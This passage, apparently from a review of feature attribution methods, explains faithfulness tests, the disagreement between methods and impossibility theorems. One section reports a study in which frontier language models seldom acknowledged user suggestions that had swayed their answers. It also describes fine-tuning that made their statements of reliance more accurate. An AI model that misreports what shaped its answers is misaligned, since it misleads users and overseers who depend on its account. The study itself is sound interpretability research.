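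They compared CAGE with direct attribution using five base methods on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and measured coverage, the proportion of the original sentences whose share of the attribution was within 50% of an equal share. The table shows some of the results.

| Base method | Llama 3 3B, direct | Llama 3 3B, CAGE | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, CAGE |
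|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.518 | 0.621 | 0.406 | 0.399 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time | 0.237 | 0.420 | 0.230 | 0.425 |

CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The gains were largest for methods that replace sentences, as the pens example suggests. Coverage is a fair measure only if every original sentence matters about equally, which may not be true. CAGE was also tested by removing the highest-ranked sentences first, though this kind of test has flaws too. It did better in all 40 comparisons on the arithmetic problems, by an average of 16%, and in all 40 reported for the two larger models on a fact-listing task and a multi-step question-answering dataset, by an average of 11%.

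### The debate over attention weights

Attention weights show how strongly a transformer draws on each token and require no further computation, but researchers disagree about whether they can serve as attributions. According to Shilpika and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights often correlated weakly with other measures of importance and that very different weights could produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the value of attention as an explanation depends on what counts as an explanation and how one tests it.

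Attention weights are difficult to use as attributions partly because a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2. In later layers, each token's vector also contains information from other tokens. After 2019, researchers therefore included the lengths of the value vectors and used attention rollout, which combines attention across layers. They then used decomposition methods to trace contributions through more of the network.

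Combining attention weights across layers does not always help. In tests by Jantsch and colleagues, rollout scored 2.5 on factual statements, below the 8.6 of a random ranking, and 28.9 on questions about a passage. Attention weights from the last layer alone did far better on both.

Raw attention can rank tokens well, sometimes better than Integrated Gradients, but its quality varies between models. In the ContextCite tests, average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Anyone using attention weights as attributions therefore has to validate them on the model in question.

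### Asking the model what it relied on

Another option that takes little computation is to ask the model to name the information its answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) compared such statements with the effect of removing the information. They gave models questions with a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The models had to end each response with a line that began "RELIED ON:" and named the information used, or "none".

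To measure influence, they asked the same question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer and repeated it in at most one of the four attempts. They counted it as non-influential if the model had originally given a different answer, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four attempts. They did not score the remaining cases. Accuracy was the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential cases, so always naming the suggestion, never naming it and guessing at random all score 0.50.

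Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. Nine of them acknowledged only 1–31% of the suggestions that influenced their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged 10% and GPT-6.1-sol 17%. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that made no difference. But suggestions seldom changed these models' answers. Wrong suggestions did so on at most 6% of trivia questions and 12% of questions about common misconceptions.

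Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on the models' own responses, changing only the final line to match the measured influence. The table gives the accuracy of three of these models on user suggestions, before and after this training. The last column covers only answers that agreed with the suggestion.

| Model | All answers | Answers that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.49 → 0.77 |
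| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.68 → 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.64 → 0.74 |

The last column is more informative. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76–0.89 over all answers, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer on their own. Among answers that match the suggestion, this rule is no better than chance, so the improvement there shows that the trained models learned to do more than check for a match.

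Training the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning did not have the same effect. Qwen3-8B scored 0.74 in its reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in its final line, the part that users read. Training on user suggestions alone also reduced its accuracy on search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because it learned to name only suggestions. Training on four kinds of information raised accuracy on search results to 0.84 and helped with some kinds not included in the training, but it barely helped with answers planted in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives the model.

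The measure of influence is a form of occlusion that gives a yes-or-no result instead of a number, so it also misses redundant information, such as a user's suggestion that a search result repeats. A trained model's statement takes only one run, whereas the removal test needs several for each piece of information. But about one in six of the statements is still wrong, and Zhou and colleagues recommend running the model again without the information when the stakes are high.

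## How can an attribution be checked against the model?

An attribution is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia from a marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A radiologist would expect the attribution to highlight the lungs, but a faithful one would highlight the marker.

Researchers can check plausibility by comparing an attribution map with what a person would have marked. Faithfulness is harder to check, because for most models nobody knows the correct attribution. Deng and colleagues report that no method of evaluating faithfulness is widely accepted as objective, and that different methods often lead to very different conclusions.

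### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They then compared the networks' Grad-CAM maps with 520 findings that radiologists had outlined on X-rays from another hospital, Stanford. The highest point of the map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When radiologists marked a single point for each finding, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

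The results varied widely between findings. The convolutional network's maps located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases at the training hospital, but thickening of the lungs' lining in only 5.3% of cases in Hanoi.

A miss can occur because the map shows the wrong location for the network's evidence, or because the network used evidence outside the outline. The hit rate can't distinguish between these cases, so it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

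Plausible maps were also poor evidence that a prediction was correct. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image's area. The table shows how often, for the convolutional network, a randomly chosen correct positive finding had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%.

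| Site | Concentration on the chest | Network's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 48% | 65% |
| Stanford | 49% | 61% |
| Hanoi | 62% | 69% |

Adding the concentration measure to an error detector based on confidence barely changed the detector's accuracy at the first two sites and lowered it in Hanoi. At a given level of confidence, more concentrated maps came with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

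None of this shows that the maps are unfaithful. If a network mistakes a blood vessel for a tumour, a faithful map would highlight a spot inside the chest and look sensible. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

### Removing the highest-ranked features

Most of these experiments remove features in the order of their attributions. Petsiuk and colleagues used two such tests for RISE, called deletion and insertion. Deletion starts with the intact input, removes features one at a time from the highest-ranked down, and records the score after each removal. A good ranking should make the score fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts with the reference input and adds the features in the same order. The score should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

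The two tests can disagree even on the fraud example. Here are the results for two rankings that both put recent payments first. The areas are calculated with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1.

| Ranking | Deletion | Area | Insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent payments, size, distance | 8, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 2, 8 | 2 |
| Recent payments, distance, size | 8, 2, 2, 0 | 2.67 | 0, 0, 6, 8 | 3.33 |

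The first ranking scores better on the deletion test because removing recent payments also removes the joint effect. Distance then has nothing left to contribute, so size is the better choice for second place. The second ranking scores better on the insertion test, where distance should come second because recent payments contribute nothing until it is added.

Achtibat and colleagues evaluate AttnLRP with a measure that combines the two tests. It is the area between two curves, one from removing the least relevant features first and the other from removing the most relevant first. Removing the least relevant first produces the same masks as insertion, in reverse order, so the measure equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. It is 0 for the first ranking and 0.67 for the second. This gives a single winner, but weighting the two tests equally is a convention.

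Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text models in 2020, apply the same idea to a fixed set of top-ranked features:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features),
sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top features).

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, because removing the right features should change the prediction a lot, and low sufficiency, because the right features on their own should nearly reproduce the prediction. Recent payments and size, as the top two features, give a comprehensiveness of 8 and a sufficiency of 6. Recent payments and distance give 6 and 2, so the first pair is better on comprehensiveness and the second on sufficiency.

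All four measures depend only on the ranking. The attributions (2, 4, 3) and (2, 400, 3) would get the same results, so these tests can't check whether the numbers have the right size.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, does use the numbers. It draws random changes to the input and compares the actual change in the score with the one that the attributions predict. When the changes are removals, the definition is

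infidelity = E[ ( Σ φi − [ f(x) − f(x with R removed) ] )² ],

where R is a random set of features and the sum runs over the features in R. Lower is better.

For the flagged payment, the Shapley values (2, 3, 3) predict that removing recent payments will lower the score by 3. The actual drop is 6, so the squared error is 9. The next table shows the average of this squared error over three choices of R. Its last row contains the three numbers with the lowest possible infidelity over all eight sets.

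| Attribution | One feature at a time | All eight sets | Everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (2, 6, 6) | 0 | 9 | 36 |
| Shapley value (2, 3, 3) | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients (2, 4, 2) | 6.7 | 5 | 0 |
| Best fit (2.75, 3.75, 3.75) | 3.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |

Occlusion gets a perfect score in the first column because that column tests exactly what occlusion measures. Any complete attribution gets a perfect score in the last column for the same reason. If the changes were tiny instead of full removals, the gradient would score best. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best.

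The best fit also assigns 2.75 to payment size, although size contributes exactly 2 in every combination. The extra 0.75 offsets some of the error on the joint effect. An attribution can thus reach low infidelity by misstating the contribution of a feature that is easy to get right.

### Altered inputs that the model has never seen

The choice of replacement values can reverse the result of a removal test. With the shopkeeper's busy card (0, 1, 0) as the reference, removing recent payments does not change the score. The ranking recent payments, distance, size then gives deletion scores of 8, 8, 2 and 0, while distance, size, recent payments gives 8, 2, 0 and 0. The ranking with recent payments first is now clearly worse.

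A further problem with images and text is that the altered inputs are usually unlike the model's training data. The score may drop because the test removed evidence, or because the model performs poorly on photographs full of grey patches.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) shows that the results can be hard to interpret. It kept only the highest-ranked parts of chest X-rays and plotted the prediction score against the fraction of the image kept. Guided Integrated Gradients had the largest area under the curve, 0.735, compared with 0.711 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. A random mask scored 0.683, higher than Grad-CAM's 0.594, although Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused.

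Grad-CAM's maps may miss what the network relies on, or the network may perform better on pixels scattered over the whole X-ray than on one isolated patch, whatever the patch contains. The paper advises caution with the metric because its results conflict with how the maps look, but this is a weak reason, since a map can look good without being faithful. The random mask's high score is a better reason for caution.

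### Retraining after removal

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say 50% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on thousands of altered images, so grey patches are no longer outside its training data. If its accuracy is still low, the removed pixels must have contained information that the rest of the image lacks.

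When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from about 77% to below 1%, but a network retrained on the altered images still reached about 64%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unlike those the original network was trained on, rather than from the loss of information.

Under ROAR, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad's plain average of noisy gradients didn't help either, but averaging their squares or taking their variance did far better than random. These results are from convolutional networks of the time and may not carry over to current models.

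The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. For example, the data for the earlier model g = 2·x1 + 6·x2 include x3, a copy of x2 that g doesn't use. If an attribution is meant to show which inputs the model uses, ranking x2 first is correct for g. ROAR removes x2 from the data and retrains. The new model uses x3 instead and loses no accuracy, so ROAR gives the attribution a low score. ROAR measures how much unique information the removed features carry about the label, which depends more on the data than on the original model.

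In 2022, Rong and colleagues identified another weakness of ROAR, which is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a method blanks out a bird exactly along its outline, the retrained network can recognise the silhouette, and the method scores badly even though it located the bird precisely. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since every method and every fraction of removed pixels needs its own training runs. Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD, fills each removed pixel with a noisy blend of its neighbours, which hides the outline and makes retraining unnecessary.

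### Training the model on incomplete inputs

ROAR trains a second model to handle missing features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose training the original model to handle them. They work at Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B this way, and they define faithfulness by two conditions:

- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of every permitted intervention to within a stated tolerance.
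- Validity: the model's training included the altered inputs that these interventions produce, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Agreement is like infidelity, but it limits the worst error instead of the average. Over the eight masks of the fraud example, the largest error is 3 for the Shapley value, 4 for Integrated Gradients and 6 for occlusion. Only the Shapley value meets a tolerance of 3. If the permitted interventions remove just one feature at a time, occlusion meets a tolerance of 0.

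A removal test on an ordinary language model doesn't meet the new requirement, validity, because the model was never trained to predict from text with blanks. Steerling-8B was trained on text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, had been replaced with a mask token, and it learned to restore them. Masking a word therefore gives it a familiar kind of input. Madsen and colleagues define a token's attribution as the drop in the output's logit when that token is masked.

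This removes the objection to ROAR, since the model under test is also the model being explained. But it doesn't settle what it should mean to remove a word. A model that learns to restore masked words learns to infer them from the others, so its prediction with a word masked comes close to the conditional average. Predictable words therefore again receive little credit. Agreement between the attribution and the measured effect is also automatic for single tokens, because the attribution is that effect. The definition doesn't guarantee agreement when several tokens are removed together.

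The validity condition is also hard to meet, because the model has to be trained or fine-tuned to satisfy it. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. Anyone explaining an existing model that was never trained on blanks can use the condition only as a warning.

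### Scores that reward keeping more text

In 2024, Zhao and Shan used soft tests to address off-distribution text. These tests scale each attribution to lie between 0 and 1 and use it as the probability of keeping or removing the token, rather than always deleting the top-ranked tokens. They replace a removed token's vector with zeros. Soft sufficiency keeps each token with that probability and measures how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the original ones, compared with an all-zero input. Soft comprehensiveness removes each token with that probability and measures how far the predictions move.

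Huang and Chan (2026) noticed that a method can do well on these tests by giving every word a high score. Higher scores keep more words in the text, and keeping more words brings the prediction closer to the original. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* demonstrates the effect on film reviews with a Llama model.

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
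|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random numbers came second, ahead of every established method in the table. Huang and Chan criticise this test even though it ranked their own method, Grad-ELLM, first.

Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's numbers to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target π. Suppose one method gives four tokens 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares, 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps 2 tokens on average and the second about 1.3. For π = 0.5, the correction leaves the first list unchanged and takes the square roots of the second, so the two methods then score the same. Huang and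 Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

On five datasets, with one Llama and one Mistral model, random numbers now had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, as they should. No method was clearly best. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them attention weights would have scored higher without a single question-answering dataset that had unusually large values.

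For comprehensiveness on short film-review sentences, random numbers also beat all eight attribution methods on one model and all but Grad-ELLM on the other. The methods generally beat random numbers only when π was above one half. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need many words for these tasks or the methods rank the wrong words highest. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the inputs are still unrealistic because vectors of zeros are unlike natural text.

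The result also depends on whether the model recomputes its attention weights when the test blanks out some tokens. It normally does, so part of the measured effect comes from attention shifting to other tokens. Holding the weights at their original values isolates the removed tokens' own contribution. Huang and Chan offer both versions and mainly use the one that recomputes the weights.

### Randomising the model

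Adebayo and colleagues proposed tests in 2018 that leave the input unchanged. If an attribution reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned parameters. An edge detector, which outlines objects without using the network, would fail this test, although its pictures can look like convincing explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of an image classifier layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the attribution maps before and after. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers. Maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were harder to judge, because both methods multiply by the pixel values, which kept the object's outline visible even where the attribution values had changed. In a second test, they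 trained a network on shuffled labels and checked whether its maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct ones.

Later work questioned how much these tests establish. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the choice of task had influenced the results. In a photograph with one central object, almost any network, trained or not, will respond mainly to that object, so similar maps may be correct for both. Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that randomising from the output down leaves the lower layers intact, and that their strongest signals tend to stay strong through the random layers above, so a faithful map should keep some of its appearance. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps do well on the test, because a noisy map made after randomisation doesn't resemble the one made before it.

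The tests can therefore expose a method that ignores the model, but passing them is weak evidence. A method that used the network's parameters to seed a random number generator would pass. In the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM passed for both networks. When only the final classification layer was randomised, the average rank correlation between old and new maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. Yet for the transformer, Grad-CAM's measure of concentration on the chest had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.22 with those from LIME and SHAP, which correlated with each other at 0.51 to 0.62. Chapagai and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM explained the transformer poorly, which the randomisation test had not revealed.

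### Benchmarks with known answers

Another approach is to build a task in which the correct attribution is known. The outlier detector of Frye and colleagues was one such test. In 2019, Yang and Kim pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. The pasted object should matter much more to the first classifier, so an attribution method should give it much more credit there. Some methods were more likely than others to credit features that mattered little to the model.

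A network may ignore a feature that someone has planted, so in 2022 Yilun Zhou, Booth and colleagues reassigned the labels so that only the planted feature could predict them. For example, every photograph gets one of two labels at random, and those with one of the labels also get a watermark. A classifier that does better than chance on new photographs must then be using the watermark, and a faithful map has to highlight it where it appears. In photographs without the watermark, the correct answer is less clear, because the classifier relies on the watermark being absent from the whole image and no particular region deserves the credit. Zhou and colleagues found deficiencies in the saliency maps, attention weights and extracted text passages that they tested.

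FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, is a dataset of computer-generated birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. The software can render the same bird without its beak, so removing a part doesn't leave a grey patch or a ragged edge. Attributions can then be checked against each part's effect on the network's score. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods and found that each had strengths and weaknesses, and that no method was best throughout.

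These benchmarks work best for coarse questions, such as whether a method gives credit to a feature the model can't be using. They are less useful for judging how a method divides the credit. The fraud score's formula is fully known, yet both (2, 3, 3) and (2, 4, 2) are valid attributions for it. A benchmark that scored attributions against one of these would penalise the other for following a different definition. With the copied column, even the claim that an unused feature should receive 0 holds for the marginal average but not for the conditional one.

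Unsurprisingly, then, evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, as Sarpong and Commey note. Results on artificial tasks also may not carry over to real ones. For example, a method may find the one local cue a network uses to spot a watermark but miss the many faint cues another network may combine to read X-rays.

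## Why do methods disagree, and what can they not guarantee?

Five methods give four different attributions for the flagged payment, although they all use the same formula and the same reference input, (0, 0, 0).

| Method | Attribution | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (2, 6, 6) | 14 | How far does the score fall if this feature alone returns to its reference value? |
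| Gradient times input | (2, 12, 6) | 20 | How far would it fall if the feature's current slope stayed constant all the way? |
| LIME, equal weights | (2, 3, 3) | 8 | How much higher is the average score of the masks that keep the feature than of those that remove it? |
| Shapley value | (2, 3, 3) | 8 | How much does the feature add, on average, when the features arrive in random order? |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 4, 2) | 8 | How much of the rise comes from the feature when all features rise together? |

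All five methods assign 2 to payment size and differ only in how they treat the joint term. Recent payments rank first or tie for first under every method, while distance ranges from a tie for first to a tie for last.

People make mistakes when they use an attribution that answers one question to answer another. Suppose the cardholder asks whether the bank would have flagged the same payment if she had made it at home. Occlusion correctly shows that it would not, because the score would fall from 8 to 2, below the threshold of 4. Subtracting the Shapley value of 3 would give a score of 5, and subtracting the Integrated Gradients value of 2 would give 6, both above the threshold.

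### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. By disagreement they meant differences in the top features, their order or the signs of their contributions. They didn't count differences in the numbers themselves, since 24 of them thought that numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable.

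The paper defines six measures based on these ideas. Suppose one method assigns contributions to a loan applicant's risk score of −5 for income, +4 for a past bankruptcy and +1 for age, while another assigns −3, +6 and −2. The table compares the two attributions. It ranks features by size, ignoring sign, and counts all three as top features.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
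| Rank agreement | Those also in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their data covered criminal defendants (7 features), credit applicants (20 features), news articles and photographs. Sampling noise explains little of the disagreement, because they used enough samples for the attributions to settle and computed Shapley values for the defendants from all 128 masks.

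On the tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly. The methods disagreed more on the credit data than on the defendant data, and at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression. On the news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 over image regions, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over pixels.

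These figures need to be compared with chance. Two random orderings of seven features share 71% of their top five on average, so a feature agreement of 0.7 for the defendants would be no better than chance. Two random orderings of 44 words, the average length of the news texts, match in about 2% of positions, so a rank agreement just under 0.1 is low but better than chance.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the times it appeared and gradient times input 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. The paper's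 headline figure is that 86% of these participants (12 people) used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and the other two used a measure of faithfulness.

Newer comparisons of attribution methods have mixed results. Grad-CAM disagreed with LIME and SHAP in a chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues. SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly agreed in a chemical-plant study by Gravanis and colleagues.

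*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes that developers control the amount of disagreement between methods when they train a model. This doesn't help with a model already in use. Agreement also doesn't make an attribution suitable for every purpose. For example, LIME and the Shapley value agree on (2, 3, 3), but both would mislead the cardholder who asks about a payment at home.

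### Eight methods as linear approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a general explanation of why methods disagree. They show that eight methods all fit a linear model to the real one, as LIME does explicitly. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs on which the two models should match, and in their loss, which measures how well they match. The loss can compare the models' scores, as squared error does, or their slopes, as gradient matching does.

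| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a LIME variant for continuous features | Input plus random noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus random noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | Input plus noise that shrinks to zero | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | Input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | Input scaled by a factor very close to 1 | Gradient matching |
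| LIME | Random masks, mostly close to the input | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | Masks that single out one feature | Squared error |

For gradient matching, the proof is short. The constant slopes with the smallest average squared distance from the real slopes are the averages of the real slopes. If the neighbourhood consists of copies of the input scaled by a random factor α, the coefficient of feature i is

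wi = E[ xi · ∂f/∂xi (α·x) ],

which is Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0. Occlusion fits the scheme less naturally, because its linear model approximates drops in the score instead of the score itself.

This account explains the split that Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data. The gradient and SmoothGrad return slopes, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients return slopes multiplied by the feature values. The two kinds of result differ even for a linear model, where both are exact.

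DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fall outside the scheme because they can give different attributions to networks that compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey cover them by including the rule for passing scores back through layers in their list of choices that cause disagreement, along with the value function, the reference, the path and the distribution of altered inputs.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an attribution's linear model fits in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of the same input where its largest error is at least d. One such neighbourhood is the straight line from the explained input to the input where the linear model's error is largest.

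The fraud score shows the trade-off. If recent payments fall by 0.01, the gradient predicts that the score will fall by 0.12, which is almost exact, while a linear model with the Shapley values as coefficients predicts a fall of 0.03. If all three features return to 0, the score falls by 8. The linear model predicts this correctly, while the gradient predicts a fall of 20.

The theorem rules out a single best explanation for every purpose, but we can conclude little from it about any particular purpose, because the input where the linear model fails may be far away or unrealistic. If the model being explained is itself linear, d is 0 and the theorem rules nothing out.

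Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the weights of a linear model. For continuous features, this criterion favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, since the other five methods return each weight times the feature's value. But when the reference is 0, that product is the feature's contribution under the linear rule. The recommendation therefore suits people who want slopes and isn't a reason to prefer slopes to contributions.

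Their argument against using masks for continuous features is stronger. Masks compare only two values of a feature, so they can miss how the score changes between them. For the score sin(π·x) at x = 1, removing x by setting it to 0 leaves the score at 0, so every mask-based method assigns x an attribution of 0. But the score reaches 1 at x = 0.5, and its slope at x = 1 is −π.

In a test on a network that predicts life expectancy, each group of methods did best on its own kind of change. Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should have little effect on the prediction. When they set those features to zero, the prediction changed least for the mask-based methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. When they added noise instead, it changed least for the gradient and SmoothGrad.

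### An impossibility theorem for small changes

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether to raise or lower a feature, a question called recourse. A developer may want to know whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attributions can't answer such questions reliably without further assumptions about the model.

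"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the Shapley axioms. If the score is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem also assumes the following:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the reference values lie outside the range of changes in question.
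- The possible models include ones that behave in the specified way inside this range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this condition.

Now choose any two behaviours of the score inside the range, such as rising and falling, and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution alone. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule answers correctly, taken over all models with the first behaviour. Sensitivity is the same minimum over all models with the second behaviour. A coin flip already achieves 1/2 on each, for a sum of 1.

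A score that depends only on payment size illustrates the proof. The payment's size is 0.5 and the reference size is 0. One model's score is twice the payment size. Another model's score rises from 0 to 1.2 at size 0.4, then falls to 0.8 at size 0.6. Both models score the payment at 1 and the reference at 0, so every complete method gives payment size an attribution of 1 in both models. But a slightly larger payment would raise the first model's score and lower the second's.

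The general proof builds such pairs for any two behaviours. The models are sums of single-feature functions, so linearity lets the proof treat each feature separately. Outside the range, the proof adjusts the slope of a straight segment until the attribution has the desired value. Because the two models then have the same attribution, the rule has the same probability p of returning "falling" for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p, so their sum is at most 1.

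The gradient easily distinguishes the two payment models, whose slopes are 2 and −2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a score is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

Some later papers misstate the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it proves that completeness and linearity can't coexist, and Sarpong and Commey say it proves that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both completeness and linearity, as Bilodeau and colleagues themselves show. The theorem limits what a user can infer from attributions with these properties.

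### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs. They then made 20 copies of each input, moved one feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range, and recorded the correct answers to two questions:

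- Recourse: is the average output higher when the feature rises than when it falls?
- Spurious features: does the output vary more than it does for 80% of other features?

To answer from an attribution, they compared its value, or its size for the second question, with a range of thresholds.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but in many cases they failed to beat guessing. On images, all the methods were comparable to guessing. The image result is hard to interpret because a single pixel may affect a network so little that the correct answers were almost arbitrary.

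Direct tests also needed little computation. Finding the correct answers took 20 model runs per feature, or about 200 for a table with ten features. The SHAP estimates for the same tables used 500 sampled masks and 100 background rows.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that querying the model directly can show whether it uses a spurious feature, provided the slope of its score has a known limit L. A change of size ε must then extend over a stretch of at least ε/L, so testing enough random values of the feature will reveal it. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In their example, where a watermark occupies ten pixels and the slope never exceeds 1, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, without false alarms.

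### Worst cases and chosen tasks

The theorem concerns the worst case, where a rule for reading attributions fails if it gives the wrong answer for even one model. Training doesn't select models to mislead anyone, so such a rule might still work on trained models. The experiments partly answer this objection, but they cover only small networks and simple rules.

Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for scores of the form a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models. However, the calculation assumes an average reference value of 0, which the stated conditions don't require. A single reference of 0.9 with n = 2 meets those conditions, and the signs then differ for only about 1% of models. A complete attribution can therefore be a much better guide to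 local behaviour when the reference is close to the input.

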